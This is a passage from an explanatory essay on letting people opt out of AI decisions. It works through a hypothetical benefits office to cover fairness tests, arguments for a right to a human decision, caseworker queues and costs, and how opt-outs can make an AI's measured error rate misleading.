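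The idea comes from economists' work on fair division, where a division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

The benefits office shows how parity and preferred impact can conflict. Here the favourable result is a correct decision, and the parity system has caseworkers deciding every claim, with a 10% error rate for both groups. The original opt-outs leave group B at 10% and lower group A's rate to 5.25%, so they pass the preferred-impact test even though group B's error rate is nearly twice group A's. Insisting on parity would mean preferring the office with only caseworkers, which makes 380 more errors a month, all on group A's claims, with no obvious benefit to anyone. Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes the better goal. That might be so when a benefit's value depends mainly on how it compares with what others get, as with a place on a shortlist.

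The tests also apply to each group as a whole, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge, and individuals may disagree with their group. Suppose the office gives group A the AI and group B caseworkers. Each group gets fewer errors than it would on the other's track, so the arrangement passes the preferred-treatment test. It also produces 600 errors in total, slightly fewer than with the opt-out. But the error rate for the 1,000 people in group B with ordinary records would double from 5% to 10%. The office would also be sorting people by group, which discrimination law often prohibits. An opt-out avoids both problems, because claimants with ordinary records can stay with the AI and the office doesn't have to ask which group anyone belongs to.

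Some researchers apply the idea to individuals. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) proposes envy-freeness as an alternative to tests that need a measure of how similar two people are. *Preference-Informed Fairness* allows departures from parity that match individuals' own preferences. By that standard, it is acceptable that the 400 people in group A face a 10% error rate while others in their group face 5%, because they wanted a caseworker and could have stayed with the AI.

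### Groups with their own models

In 2019 Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes developed a version of the preference test based on accuracy. A developer trains a separate model for each group, and each group's model should be at least as accurate for its members as a shared model that ignores group membership, or another group's model. If it is, people have no reason, on average, to hide or misstate their group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the developer doesn't know people's groups, using a method that also learns how to divide them.

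A group's own model may be no better than the shared one. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) tested separate models on several datasets. They did well where the groups were balanced, but on Ham10000, a set of skin lesion images, they were no better than the shared model, whether the researchers divided patients by gender or by age. The only way to avoid harming any group was then to use the shared model for everyone, which helped no group. The test left out the original method's procedure for choosing which characteristics to use, so it may understate how well that method works. Small groups face a particular difficulty, because a model trained only on their members has little data to learn from.

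A human track may help people in groups too small to have a good model of their own. A caseworker can read a letter from a foreign employer without having seen thousands of similar ones.

### Choosing what to tell the model

In these methods, the developer infers the groups' preferences from the results instead of asking them, on the assumption that people want favourable or accurate decisions. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes something closer to a real choice. In its "participatory systems", people decide whether to give a model personal information such as their age, sex or HIV status. Those who refuse get a prediction from a generic model that doesn't use it.

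On average, the system should give people who disclose information more accurate predictions than they would have got without disclosing it, and give people who disclose nothing predictions at least as accurate as the generic model's.

Joren and colleagues give an example with 101 people in four groups:

| | People | Errors if the model uses age and sex | Errors with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
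| Older women | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Older men | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Younger men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 101 | 24 | 50 |

Requiring everyone to disclose their information cuts errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 affect older women, who were better off before. If people can choose, older women withhold their information, younger women and older men disclose theirs, and the errors disappear. Younger men get the same predictions either way, so they have no reason to disclose.

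This resembles the benefits office, where the AI is better overall but worse for a minority who can leave. The important difference is that the benefits office doesn't promise people who refuse the AI that a caseworker will be at least as accurate. For the 400 people in group A who leave, the caseworker's error rate is twice the AI's.

### When people misjudge their own prospects

Joren and colleagues assume that people weigh the benefit of disclosing information against its downsides for them, and that the benefit depends on how accurate the prediction is. People who have never seen an error rate may not be able to weigh these. The high-scoring applicants who withheld their test scores from Dartmouth knew their scores and still misjudged what they meant.

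Modest misjudgment can undo much of an opt-out's benefit. Suppose 800 people still leave from group B, but only 400 have unusual records and the other 400 wrongly believe they do. The AI now decides 600 unusual records and gets 210 wrong. Group B's error rate rises from 10% to 16%, and the office's total errors rise from 620 to 740. Although everyone has chosen freely, 1,000 people are on the track that is worse for them, because 600 should have left and 400 should have stayed.

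Participatory systems have some protection against such mistakes. They show people how much accuracy they can expect to gain by disclosing each item, and the developer removes any option that brings no gain. Someone who still chooses badly gets a generic prediction, which is no worse than the one they would get from an ordinary system that doesn't request personal information. But the estimates need enough data on each group, and they describe the group's average, so an unusual member can follow an accurate estimate and still get a less accurate prediction.

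An office could adopt the first of these protections by publishing how often the AI and the caseworkers each make mistakes on different kinds of record. Removing the opt-out for people it doesn't help would be harder to justify. The 400 people in group A who opted out may know that the AI is more accurate and still want to deal with a person, in which case they haven't misjudged anything.

Joren and colleagues also point out that some people prefer inaccurate predictions. A patient waiting for a transplant may gain if a model overestimates the risk of organ failure. A claimant who isn't entitled to a benefit would prefer whichever track is more likely to pay them by mistake. Satisfying that preference doesn't make decisions fairer, so an office should judge its opt-out by how many decisions are correct, not by how many people got the result they wanted.

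### Is there a right to a human decision?

According to *The right to human decision*, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision. It may be a right to appeal, to opt out, or to keep machines out of certain decisions.

Huq (2020), a law professor, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that there is no good general case for such a right. He is mainly concerned with decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. He accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. He also thinks the right makes most sense as a right to human judgment after a machine has classified someone, so some of his evidence concerns appeals and overrides more than opt-outs.

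Huq questions whether accuracy justifies the right. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that adding a human can increase errors. Studies have found, for example, that probation officers made computed risk scores less accurate when they changed them. Huq considers it a serious problem if a machine's errors fall more heavily on one race or sex, but he doesn't think returning to more error-prone humans solves it.

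The benefits office seems to be a counterexample, since the AI is better overall and the opt-out still reduces errors. Huq anticipates this kind of reply and discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until an official investigated. A right to a human decision would help people like her, but Huq sees no reason to expect that the people who ask for a human will be those with relevant information the machine lacks. Wealth, education and social class may better predict who asks, and some people whom the machine rightly refused will persuade a human to approve them.

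This objection is about who uses the right, and the threshold of one in six quantifies it for the benefits office. The existing evidence gives Huq some support. Travellers who decline face checks mention privacy more often than accuracy, and the applicants in the Philippines who avoided the AI don't seem to have done so because it would have misjudged them. Still, neither Huq nor supporters of the right can assume they know whether the people the AI serves badly will be the ones to leave.

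Huq argues that if an AI system lacks some relevant information about people, the state should improve its data instead of correcting one case at a time, which may even delay fixing the system for everyone. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the system doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the usual industry standards. This right would do more than an opt-out for the 200 people with unusual records who never ask for a caseworker. But a claimant whose rent is due this month can't wait for a better model. The state could improve the AI and let people avoid it in the meantime, so the two rights conflict only if there isn't enough money for both.

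### Respect, whatever the result

Huq doubts another possible justification for the right, that a human decision treats people with more dignity. A busy official may judge someone in a few minutes, ask about their failings in front of others, or take a dislike to them. Welfare claimants already suffer stigma, and some might find it less humiliating to deal with a machine that has no opinion of them.

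That seems true of some people, but it is a better argument for offering a choice than for having AI decide every case. If one claimant finds it humiliating to deal with a caseworker and another finds it insulting to be judged by software, an opt-out lets each avoid the treatment they mind most. This also fits the survey finding that people didn't value an opt-out more when the AI made more errors.

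Huq suggests that wanting a human when a machine would do as well may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" that the next generation may not share. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the broader argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which comparing human and machine flaws leaves out.

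Even if Huq is correct that such a preference can't support a right, an institution can have good reason to satisfy it. Offices let people choose between a letter and a phone call even though no one has a right to the phone call. How much an office should spend on satisfying the preference depends on what caseworkers cost and how long other claimants have to wait.

Some people also feel that a machine judges them by statistics about others rather than as individuals. Huq answers that machines can take account of individual details, and that people rely on generalisations too. He adds that general evidence is an acceptable basis for predictions, just as it is acceptable to require everyone to wear a seat belt. He sees more of a problem with using it to establish past facts to hold someone responsible, but says that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions. His answer fits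 bail decisions better than benefits decisions. Whether a claimant worked abroad for nine years is a fact about the past, and if the AI flags it as doubtful because most people with similar files didn't, she can reasonably complain that nobody looked at her evidence.

### Should like cases be decided alike?

The state should treat like cases alike. This is a basic principle of public administration, and a two-track system seems inherently to violate it. If two claimants have identical records and are both entitled to a benefit, but only one opts out, one may be paid and the other refused. For people with ordinary records, the chance of a wrong decision is 5% on one track and 10% on the other, a difference unrelated to what the law entitles them to.

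One reply is that human decision-makers already treat like cases differently. Huq gives the example of American federal judges, who gained more freedom in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. According to one study he cites, differences between judges then doubled, and a defendant could get a sentence six months longer because of which judge heard the case. An office with many caseworkers has the same kind of problem. Claimants usually can't choose their caseworker, but a two-track system at least lets them choose between a human and an AI.

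However, if inconsistency between caseworkers is bad, that is also a reason to send more claims to the AI, which would apply the same model to everybody. But consistency isn't enough by itself, since the AI in the example is consistently bad at judging unusual records. Two people with equally strong claims are also like cases, even if only one of them has worked abroad, yet the AI treats them very differently. An opt-out can therefore make treatment less equal between people with the same paperwork but more equal between people with the same entitlement. The second kind of equality surely matters more, since paperwork is only there to establish entitlement.

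The objection is stronger if people can exploit the difference between tracks. Suppose caseworkers mostly err by paying people who aren't entitled, while the AI mostly errs by refusing people who are. Claimants with weak cases will then opt out to improve their chances. Lawyers call a similar practice forum shopping, and courts try to discourage it. An office could reduce the problem by holding both tracks to the same rules and standard of proof, but it couldn't eliminate the problem, because the tracks would still make different mistakes.

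How much a person's choice excuses the difference in treatment also depends on whether the choice was a real one. A claimant who knew the error rates and chose a caseworker has little to complain about if the caseworker errs. A claimant who stayed with the AI because she couldn't read the language of the letter offering a caseworker can fairly say that the office treated her worse than someone just like her.

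### Refusing an AI diagnosis

Philosophers have argued most directly for a right to refuse AI in the field of medicine. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) argue that patients diagnosed with the help of AI should be able to get a second opinion, though not necessarily from a physician. They had earlier defended a stronger right, to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether, for three reasons. First, physicians help patients form their values and act on them, and patients may lose this help if a machine plans their treatment. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque. Third, people can reasonably worry about how the spread of AI will affect health care and society in the long run, and not want to take part in it.

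The last reason is unusual because it doesn't depend on how the AI would treat the patient who refuses. Someone could agree that the AI is accurate, unbiased and pleasant to deal with and still object to it, as a vegetarian can object to a meal that wouldn't harm them.

If a right is based on reasonable worries, somebody has to decide which worries are reasonable. A doctor doesn't normally ask whether a patient's religion is rational before respecting a refusal of treatment. Autonomy is a simpler basis, since it protects the refusal without anyone having to assess the reasons. It also fits Ploug's point in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* that patients differ in how they value accuracy, bias and the part AI plays in their care.

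A right to refuse AI isn't automatically a right to care without it. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish a patient's claim to keep AI away from their data or diagnosis, which can be strong, from a claim that the hospital must supply a separate pathway without AI, which is weaker because the pathway would use staff and money that other patients need. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that the right to refuse means something only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Some respondents in the PEG-AI survey doubted that such an alternative would survive if AI became standard and doctors lost the skills to work without it.

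### When the human track is less accurate

The benefits example assumes that some people are better off with a human. In medicine, this may be true of fewer and fewer patients. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

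If these figures carried over to a hospital, 100 emergency patients who refused the AI would receive about 33 more wrong diagnoses in total. This is the strongest example in this field for staying on the AI track.

The cases were simulated, though, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results don't establish what happens to patients. In a simulation, every question the AI asks can be answered, while a real patient may be confused, frightened or unable to speak. A hospital would also normally send its hardest cases to specialists rather than generalists, so 36% probably understates the accuracy a patient who refused AI would get. That objection is weaker for the gap on the emergency cases, because generalists do treat patients like those. Microsoft has planned a study with a Boston hospital, which should provide more evidence.

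A patient also can't tell from an average whether to refuse. Temsah and colleagues argue that refusal can be rational for people from populations that were poorly represented when developers built or tested a system. Going by the emergency figures, if physicians did equally well with everyone, refusing the AI would improve a group's chances only if its accuracy for that group were more than 33 percentage points below its average. A gap that large is imaginable, since the AI in the benefits office has a shortfall of 27 points on unusual records, but a patient would need evidence of one. Patients can get that evidence only if hospitals disclose how well the system performs for different groups, as Temsah and colleagues recommend.

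Temsah and colleagues also warn that patients who refuse AI could end up with second-class care. This could happen at the benefits office without any ill will. Suppose the office improves its AI until it errs on 5% of unusual records, the same rate as for everyone else. If the AI decided every claim, both groups would have an error rate of 5%. But if the same 1,200 people keep opting out because they remember how the old system treated them, the error rate is 5.25% for group A and 7% for group B. The opt-out once protected group B, but now it leaves them with worse service than group A. The office can only change that by convincing people that its AI has improved, when they have good reason to distrust it.

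## What does the human track cost, and who waits?

So far, everyone who opted out of the benefits office's AI got a caseworker immediately. A real office has a limited number of caseworkers, so when too many people ask for one, some have to wait.

The AI has no comparable limit. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical study of how firms should combine chatbots with staff, treats a chatbot as having a fixed development cost and almost no congestion, while the cost of live agents rises with the number employed. Hiring and training caseworkers also takes time, so the number of human decisions an office can make is more or less fixed for some months. In the study's model, a firm that adds a chatbot may do best to keep its staff and have them provide a better service, so adding AI doesn't necessarily mean employing fewer people.

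### How the queue grows

Suppose a claim takes a caseworker an hour on average, and the office has 1,250 hours of caseworkers' time a month. It can then decide 1,250 claims. The simplest formula for a waiting line is:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The time runs from the request to the decision, in months. Capacity and arrivals are both in claims a month.

| Opt-outs a month | Spare capacity | Average time | Compared with 1,000 opt-outs |
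|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 1/250 of a month | 1 |
| 1,100 | 150 | 1/150 of a month | 1.7 times |
| 1,200 | 50 | 1/50 of a month | 5 times |
| 1,240 | 10 | 1/10 of a month, or two working days | 25 times |

If opt-outs rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a month, the average time to a decision becomes five times longer. If they stay above 1,250 a month, the backlog keeps growing. At 1,300 it grows by 50 claims a month and reaches 600 after a year, which is nearly half a month's work. At 1,500 it reaches 3,000 after a year. If an office with 1,200 opt-outs a month mixed in 880 other claims to hide who had opted out, it would have 2,080 claims to decide each month and would fall behind by 830 a month.

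Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, which shows what the simple one takes for granted. The average wait before anyone starts on a case is the product of three numbers:

- congestion, ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use
- variability, (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their average
- the average time the team takes to handle a case.

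When opt-outs rise from 1,000 to 1,200, ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.96 and the congestion factor rises from 4 to 24. If c is 1, the variability factor is also 1, so a claim waits for 24 handling times instead of 4. With the claim's own handling time included, the total rises from 5 handling times to 25, which is the fivefold increase in the table.

The simple formula therefore assumes that c is 1. If case lengths vary more than that, waits are longer. The formula also assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that nobody gives up waiting, and that demand stays the same long enough for the average wait to settle, which can take years when the office is close to capacity. If a letter prompted hundreds of people to ask in the same week, their requests would not arrive at random, and the queue would grow.

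Finally, the formula treats the whole team as one very fast caseworker. With ten caseworkers who each decide 125 claims a month, going from 1,000 to 1,200 opt-outs makes the total time only about 2.6 times as long, because much of it is time a caseworker spends on the claim, which doesn't change. But the wait before a caseworker opens the file grows about tenfold.

The formula also shows why a small human track is expensive. An office with 1,200 opt-outs a month needs capacity for 1,250 to keep the average time at 1/50 of a month, so 4% of its capacity is idle. An office with 100 opt-outs a month needs capacity for 150 to keep the same average time, so a third of its capacity is idle.

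### Harder cases take longer

Caseworkers' average of one hour per claim covered all claims, and the people who opt out may have harder ones. Suppose an ordinary claim takes 50 minutes and one with unusual records takes 150, so that the average for all 10,000 claims is 60 minutes. Of the original 1,200 people who opted out, 800 have unusual records, which raises the average for the 1,200 claims to about 117 minutes. The office's 1,250 hours are enough for only about 640 of these claims, so an office that had planned for an hour each would fall behind by about 560 claims a month.

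The cost per claim has nearly doubled, although nobody is working more slowly. A manager who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the human track was inefficient and cut its staff, which would lengthen the queue further. To judge efficiency fairly, the office would have to compare how long caseworkers take on the same kinds of claim before and after.

Waits could be slightly shorter, however, if the cases that reach the human track vary less in length. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (2022) assumes that the questions a virtual agent can't answer are more similar in length than questions in general. That is plausible when software passes on whatever it can't handle, but less so when people choose for themselves, since some of them have simple cases and just want to deal with a person.

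### Giving the caseworkers AI

An overloaded office might let an AI draft the caseworkers' decisions. Bartolucci and Vivo's main result is that this can lengthen the queue even if it reduces the average time per case, because a few missed errors later take a long time to fix.

For example, suppose checking a draft takes half an hour, but 5% of drafts contain a mistake that the caseworker misses and that takes eight hours to fix. The average time per claim falls from 60 minutes to 54. With 1,000 opt-outs a month, however, the wait before a caseworker starts on a claim gets more than a third longer. With 1,200, it gets over 40% shorter, because the office is so close to capacity that saving six minutes per claim shortens the wait more than the occasional long repair lengthens it. AI drafts are therefore most useful to an office that is already close to capacity.

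In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a busy reviewer rationally lets more of the AI's drafts through unread, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the cases behind it. A claimant who opts out in a busy month could therefore wait longer than usual and still get the AI's answer. This is a theoretical result, and it doesn't show how strongly real caseworkers react to a queue.

### When delay keeps the opt-out rate low

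People will put up with some delay to reach a human. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent customer service request. More than three-quarters of those who used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used a live agent. But chatbots resolved only about 34% to 42% of requests, while live agents resolved about 79% to 87%. Chatbots have improved a good deal since, so the gap in resolution rates is probably smaller now.

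The researchers then ran experiments in which participants spent real time waiting. Participants could queue for a channel that always solved the problem, or first try one that had no queue but sometimes failed, in which case they had to join the queue. Suppose the human channel takes ten minutes, and the chatbot takes two and fails half the time. Starting with the chatbot then takes seven minutes on average, three fewer than going straight to the human. Participants used the chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time.

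Much of the reluctance to use the chatbot remained when the researchers removed the labels and participants didn't know which channel stood for a bot, so that part wasn't a reaction to machines. People disliked the uncertainty and the prospect of a transfer, and an aversion to algorithms added to this when the waits were long. Showing the average total wait for each channel made people more willing to use the chatbot. Using a model, Kagan and colleagues estimate that measures like this could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy system. Publishing waiting times may be the cheapest remedy for an office short of caseworkers.

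Long waits also deter people from asking for a human. Suppose 1,600 claimants a month would opt out without any delay, and each working day of expected delay deters 180 of them. If caseworkers can handle 1,250 cases a month, opt-outs settle at 1,240 and the average delay at two days, since 1,600 − (2 × 180) = 1,240. The office sees an opt-out rate of 12.4% and a queue that looks stable, while the 360 people who wanted a caseworker but gave up appear in its figures as satisfied users of the AI.

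If the office now hires enough staff to decide another 100 claims a month, opt-outs rise by 96 and the average time falls only to about a day and a half. Those 96 extra people a month get the human decision they wanted, but to a manager the hiring seems to have achieved nothing. In this situation, the opt-out rate mostly reflects how many caseworkers the office employs.

Whether people choose the slower human track also depends on how long they can wait, which has little to do with how badly the AI would treat them. A claimant with an unusual record and rent due on Friday may choose an AI decision today with a 35% chance of error over a human decision next month with a 10% chance.

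### Keeping caseworkers in practice

Before the AI arrived, the office would have needed 80 caseworkers to decide 10,000 claims a month. Each would have decided 125, of which about 12 would have involved unusual records. With the AI and the original opt-outs, ten caseworkers decide 120 claims each, of which 80 involve unusual records. This gives them far more practice at hard claims, so they might well get better at them, but they get less practice at ordinary ones, and new recruits have fewer easy claims to learn on.

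The danger is greater when hardly anyone opts out. If only 300 people opt out, each of the ten caseworkers decides one or two claims a working day and presumably does other work in between. They may become less accurate, or slower, which reduces capacity.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how caseworkers' skills change in two-track systems, but the example shows how much skill they could lose before the opt-out stopped reducing errors. The AI would have got 25% of the original leavers' claims wrong, and caseworkers get 10% wrong. If caseworkers lost enough skill to get 15% wrong, they would make 60 more errors a month, but people who opted out would still face fewer errors on average than with the AI.

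### What an interview costs

The best measurements of time and money come from the Philippine hiring experiment, where using an AI interviewer shifted the wait from the interview to the recruiter's decision. Among remote applicants who started a job, the median time from application to first day was 22 days with an AI interviewer and 19 with a human, and the averages were about 25 and 20 days. Chance could explain these differences, but only barely. Jabarian and Henkel had expected that recruiters might need longer to review an applicant they had never spoken to.

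They also made rough estimates of cost. A human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage market such as the Philippines and $6.37 in a high-wage one. An AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier, plus $10,000 to set the system up. With the cheapest AI, the savings cover the set-up cost after 8,475 interviews in the Philippines and 1,972 in a high-wage market. With the most expensive AI, they never do in the Philippines, because each AI interview costs more than a human one.

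Offering a choice of interviewer is cheap by these figures. Each applicant who picks a human costs the firm an extra $1.18 in the Philippines, or $5.07 in a high-wage market. If 22% do so, the firm needs about 10,900 applicants instead of 8,475 to recover its set-up cost. However, the estimates come from adjusted figures, not the firm's accounts. They also include the interviewer's time but not the time recruiters spend reviewing an interview afterwards, which is where the delay arose. An interview of ten or twenty minutes is also a small task compared with deciding a disputed benefit claim or a mortgage application.

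### What California expected its opt-out to cost

A first official estimate of the cost of California's draft rules on automated decisions covered notices, opt-outs and requests for information, but not the staff on the human track, who would decide the cases of people who opted out. In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) put the first-year cost at $21,874 to $32,810 per business, assuming four to six hours of a software developer's time a day for 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour. The total depended on how many businesses the rules covered. It averaged $835 million in the first year, with $125 million to $250 million a year after that.

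Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, pointed out the omission but did not separately estimate the cost of the missing staff. They wrote for the California Chamber of Commerce, which had an interest in a high estimate. But they were surely right that a business that has fully automated a decision would have to create and run another process for it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that 5,233 firms will have to comply with the part on automated decisions, at a cost of about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $8,600 per firm per year. That is much less than a full-time employee's salary. The agency attributes the lower cost to the smaller number of firms and mentions no allowance for human decision-makers.

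The low figure could still be about right if most firms use the rules' alternatives to the opt-out and never run a human track. For a firm that offers the opt-out, the cost depends mainly on how many people use it and how long their cases take, and neither estimate includes those numbers.

### Sharing out too few caseworkers

Suppose budget cuts mean the benefits office can take only 600 opt-outs a month, while the original 1,200 people still ask. The office sends the rest back to the AI at once, so nobody queues. For simplicity, all claims take equally long. Sending an unusual record to a caseworker still prevents 0.25 errors on average, while sending any other claim adds 0.05, so the total number of errors depends on whose opt-outs the office accepts.

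| Rule | Unusual records decided by caseworkers | Other claims decided by caseworkers | Office's errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human track | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Fee | 300 | 300 | 740 |
| First come, first served | 400 | 200 | 710 |
| Half the places reserved for unusual records | 467 | 133 | 690 |
| Priority by need | 600 | 0 | 650 |

The row for first come, first served is based on the assumption that people with and without unusual records ask equally quickly. In practice, the rule favours people who hear about the option early and can fill in a form the same day. If the office lets a queue build up instead of capping the places, the rule favours people who can wait.

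A fee favours people with money. Under the table's assumptions, it deters 500 of the 800 people with unusual records but only 100 of the 400 in group A, who are better off. A fee might make sense for an airline's customers, but people who claim benefits are short of money, and the office would be charging them to avoid mistakes made by its own system.

Giving priority to the people who most need a human prevents the most errors. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) simulates a version of this in online customer support, where a platform admits people to the human queue only if they would gain enough from it and sends the rest to an AI. The gain shrinks as the queue lengthens, and users who are sensitive to delay can end up worse off waiting for a human than getting immediate help from the AI. Turning away people who would gain little keeps the queue short for those who would gain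 more.

A real office would find it hard to identify these people. The simulation's best rule uses the true gains, which an office would have to estimate. If the office asks claimants whether their records are unusual, some will exaggerate, and if it uses software to decide, the software may miss the same people the AI misjudges. The rule also gives the 400 people in group A no chance of a caseworker, however much they mind being judged by a machine. Reserving half the places is a compromise that gives them some chance and does less damage if the office classifies people badly.

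The office could also drop the opt-out and use its 600 places for appeals. Suppose half of the AI's 800 errors are wrongful refusals, 300 of those 400 people appeal, and so do 300 people whom the AI rightly refused. If reviewers get 10% of appeals wrong, they correct 270 errors and introduce 30, leaving 560 errors. That is fewer than under any rule in the table, because people appeal after seeing the result, so caseworkers spend more of their time on claims the AI got wrong. But if only 100 of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 500 of the rightly refused, 760 errors remain. Appeals work well for people who recognise a mistake, can contest it, and can manage without the money in the meantime.

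Appeals also put everyone through the AI first, the kind of two-stage process that participants in the chatbot experiments tried to avoid. Kagan and colleagues found that people were more willing to start with the chatbot when they would have a shorter wait for a human if it failed, so an office that relies on appeals has good reason to decide them quickly.

In California, a business that offers the opt-out can't send people back to the AI when its staff are overloaded, and it generally can't charge people for opting out. It can hire more staff or let people wait. If the queue gets too long, it can replace the opt-out with an appeal.

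## Can opt-outs hide an AI system's failures?

When the benefits office's AI decided all 10,000 claims, it got 800 wrong, an error rate of 8%. With the original opt-outs, it decides 8,800 claims and gets 500 wrong: 380 from group A, 50 from people in group B with ordinary records, and 70 from the 200 people with unusual records who stayed. Its error rate falls to 5.7%, even though the office hasn't changed the model. The AI would get 300 of the 1,200 claims from people who opted out wrong (25%), so its error rate would still be 8% if it decided everyone's claim.

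The measured gap between the groups shrinks too. Among people who stay in the AI track, the AI errs on 5% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's, so the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 5. An auditor who saw only that track might well conclude that the office had fixed most of the problem.

The 5.7% figure accurately measures how often the AI gets stayers' claims wrong, but it is misleading as a measure of the AI in general. Suppose a manager compares it with the caseworkers' 10% and closes the human track. She expects errors to fall from 620 a month to about 570, but they rise to 800 because the people the AI serves worst are back on the AI track.

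### The rule behind the difference

For each claim, let E be 1 if the AI would decide it wrongly and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the claimant stays with the AI and 0 if they leave. All averages below are over the 10,000 claims.

1. The AI-track error rate is the average of E × S divided by the average of S, which is 0.05 / 0.88 = 0.057.
2. The full-population error rate is the average of E, which is 0.08.
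3. The first rate minus the second is (average of E × S − average of E × average of S) / average of S.
4. The part in brackets is the covariance of E and S, a measure of whether two things tend to occur together. Here it is 0.05 − (0.08 × 0.88) = −0.0204.

This gives the general rule:

AI-track error rate − full-population error rate = covariance of error and staying / share who stay

In the example, −0.0204 / 0.88 is about −0.023, or −2.3 percentage points. The AI looks better than it is if the people it would misjudge are less likely to stay than others, and worse if they are more likely to stay. If leaving is unrelated to errors, the two rates are the same.

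The difference also equals the share of people who leave multiplied by the stayers' error rate minus the leavers' error rate: 12% × (5.7% − 25%) = −2.3 points. A few leavers whom the AI would serve much worse than the stayers can therefore distort the figure as much as many leavers whom it would serve slightly worse.

The rule applies to any dataset that misses part of a population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, points out that it holds exactly by algebra, whatever the reason people are missing. But the recorded values must be right, so the office would need to know which of the AI's decisions were wrong. Claimants seldom report wrong payments, and a real office would therefore probably count fewer than 500 errors to begin with.

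Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. After one month, the usual 95% margin of error puts the AI-track rate between 5.2% and 6.2%. After a year of similar months, it is between 5.5% and 5.8%, so the office is more certain of a number that is still well below 8%. If the AI decided about 135 claims drawn at random from all 10,000, the resulting rate would typically be as close to 8% as the rate from the 8,800 stayers. Meng gives a more extreme example from the 2016 US election. Trump voters seem to have been very slightly less likely than others to report their preference in a large survey. The correlation was only about −0.005, but it would make answers from 2.3 million people no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

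### When the AI looks worse than it is

If all 1,200 leavers come from group A, the AI gets 740 of the remaining 8,800 claims wrong, or 8.4%. This makes the AI look worse than it is, because it would have served the people who left well.

The AI is the same in every row of this table, with a full-population error rate of 8%:

| Who leaves | AI-track error rate | Gap between groups on the AI track | Office's errors a month |
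|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.0% | 15 points | 800 |
| 400 from group A and all 1,000 with unusual records | 5.0% | None | 570 |
| 400 from group A and 800 with unusual records | 5.7% | 5 points | 620 |
| 1,050 from group A and 150 with unusual records | 7.9% | 14 points | 815 |
| 1,200 at random | 8.0% | 15 points | 824 |
| 1,200 from group A | 8.4% | 15 points | 860 |

The second row has the fewest errors because everyone with an unusual record gets a caseworker, but it also hides the most about the AI's failures. The AI's results contain no unusual records and show a 5% error rate for both groups, so the office has no sign that the AI would get 35% of unusual records wrong.

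In the fourth row, the AI-track error rate falls slightly while the office makes more errors than it did without an opt-out. The AI looks better than it is whenever the share of leavers with unusual records is higher than the share among all claimants, which is one in ten. But the opt-out reduces the office's errors only if more than one in six leavers have unusual records, and in this row one in eight do. A falling error rate on the AI track therefore doesn't show that the opt-out is helping anyone.

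### What the hiring experiment implies

In the Philippine hiring experiment, stronger applicants were slightly more likely to choose a human interviewer. The applicants who chose the AI therefore scored a little lower than those Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned to it, who represent all applicants. An employer who looked only at applicants who chose the AI would slightly underestimate how well applicants would score if the AI interviewed everyone.

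However, a low test score is not an AI error. The experiment did not count errors, such as interviews that lead a recruiter to reject someone who would have done the job well. The test scores therefore don't show whether the departure of strong applicants hides errors or makes the AI look worse than it is. It hides errors if AI interviews are especially bad at bringing out strong applicants' abilities, and it makes the AI look worse if they are especially bad with weak applicants.

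They do give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Meng also writes the rule as a product of three numbers: the correlation between being recorded and the thing measured, the square root of the ratio of missing to recorded people, and the standard deviation of the thing measured. An applicant's choice explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, which means the correlation was below 0.1. Suppose the choice is no more strongly correlated with the AI's errors, 22% of people leave, and the error rate for the full population is 8%. The error rate on the AI track would then be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, between 6.6% and 9.4%.

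The choice to opt out could easily be more closely related to the AI's errors than to applicants' test scores. For example, applicants whose accents the AI often mishears may have learned from other voice systems that they are often misheard. Many of them could opt out without changing the average test score much.

### Retraining on the people who stayed

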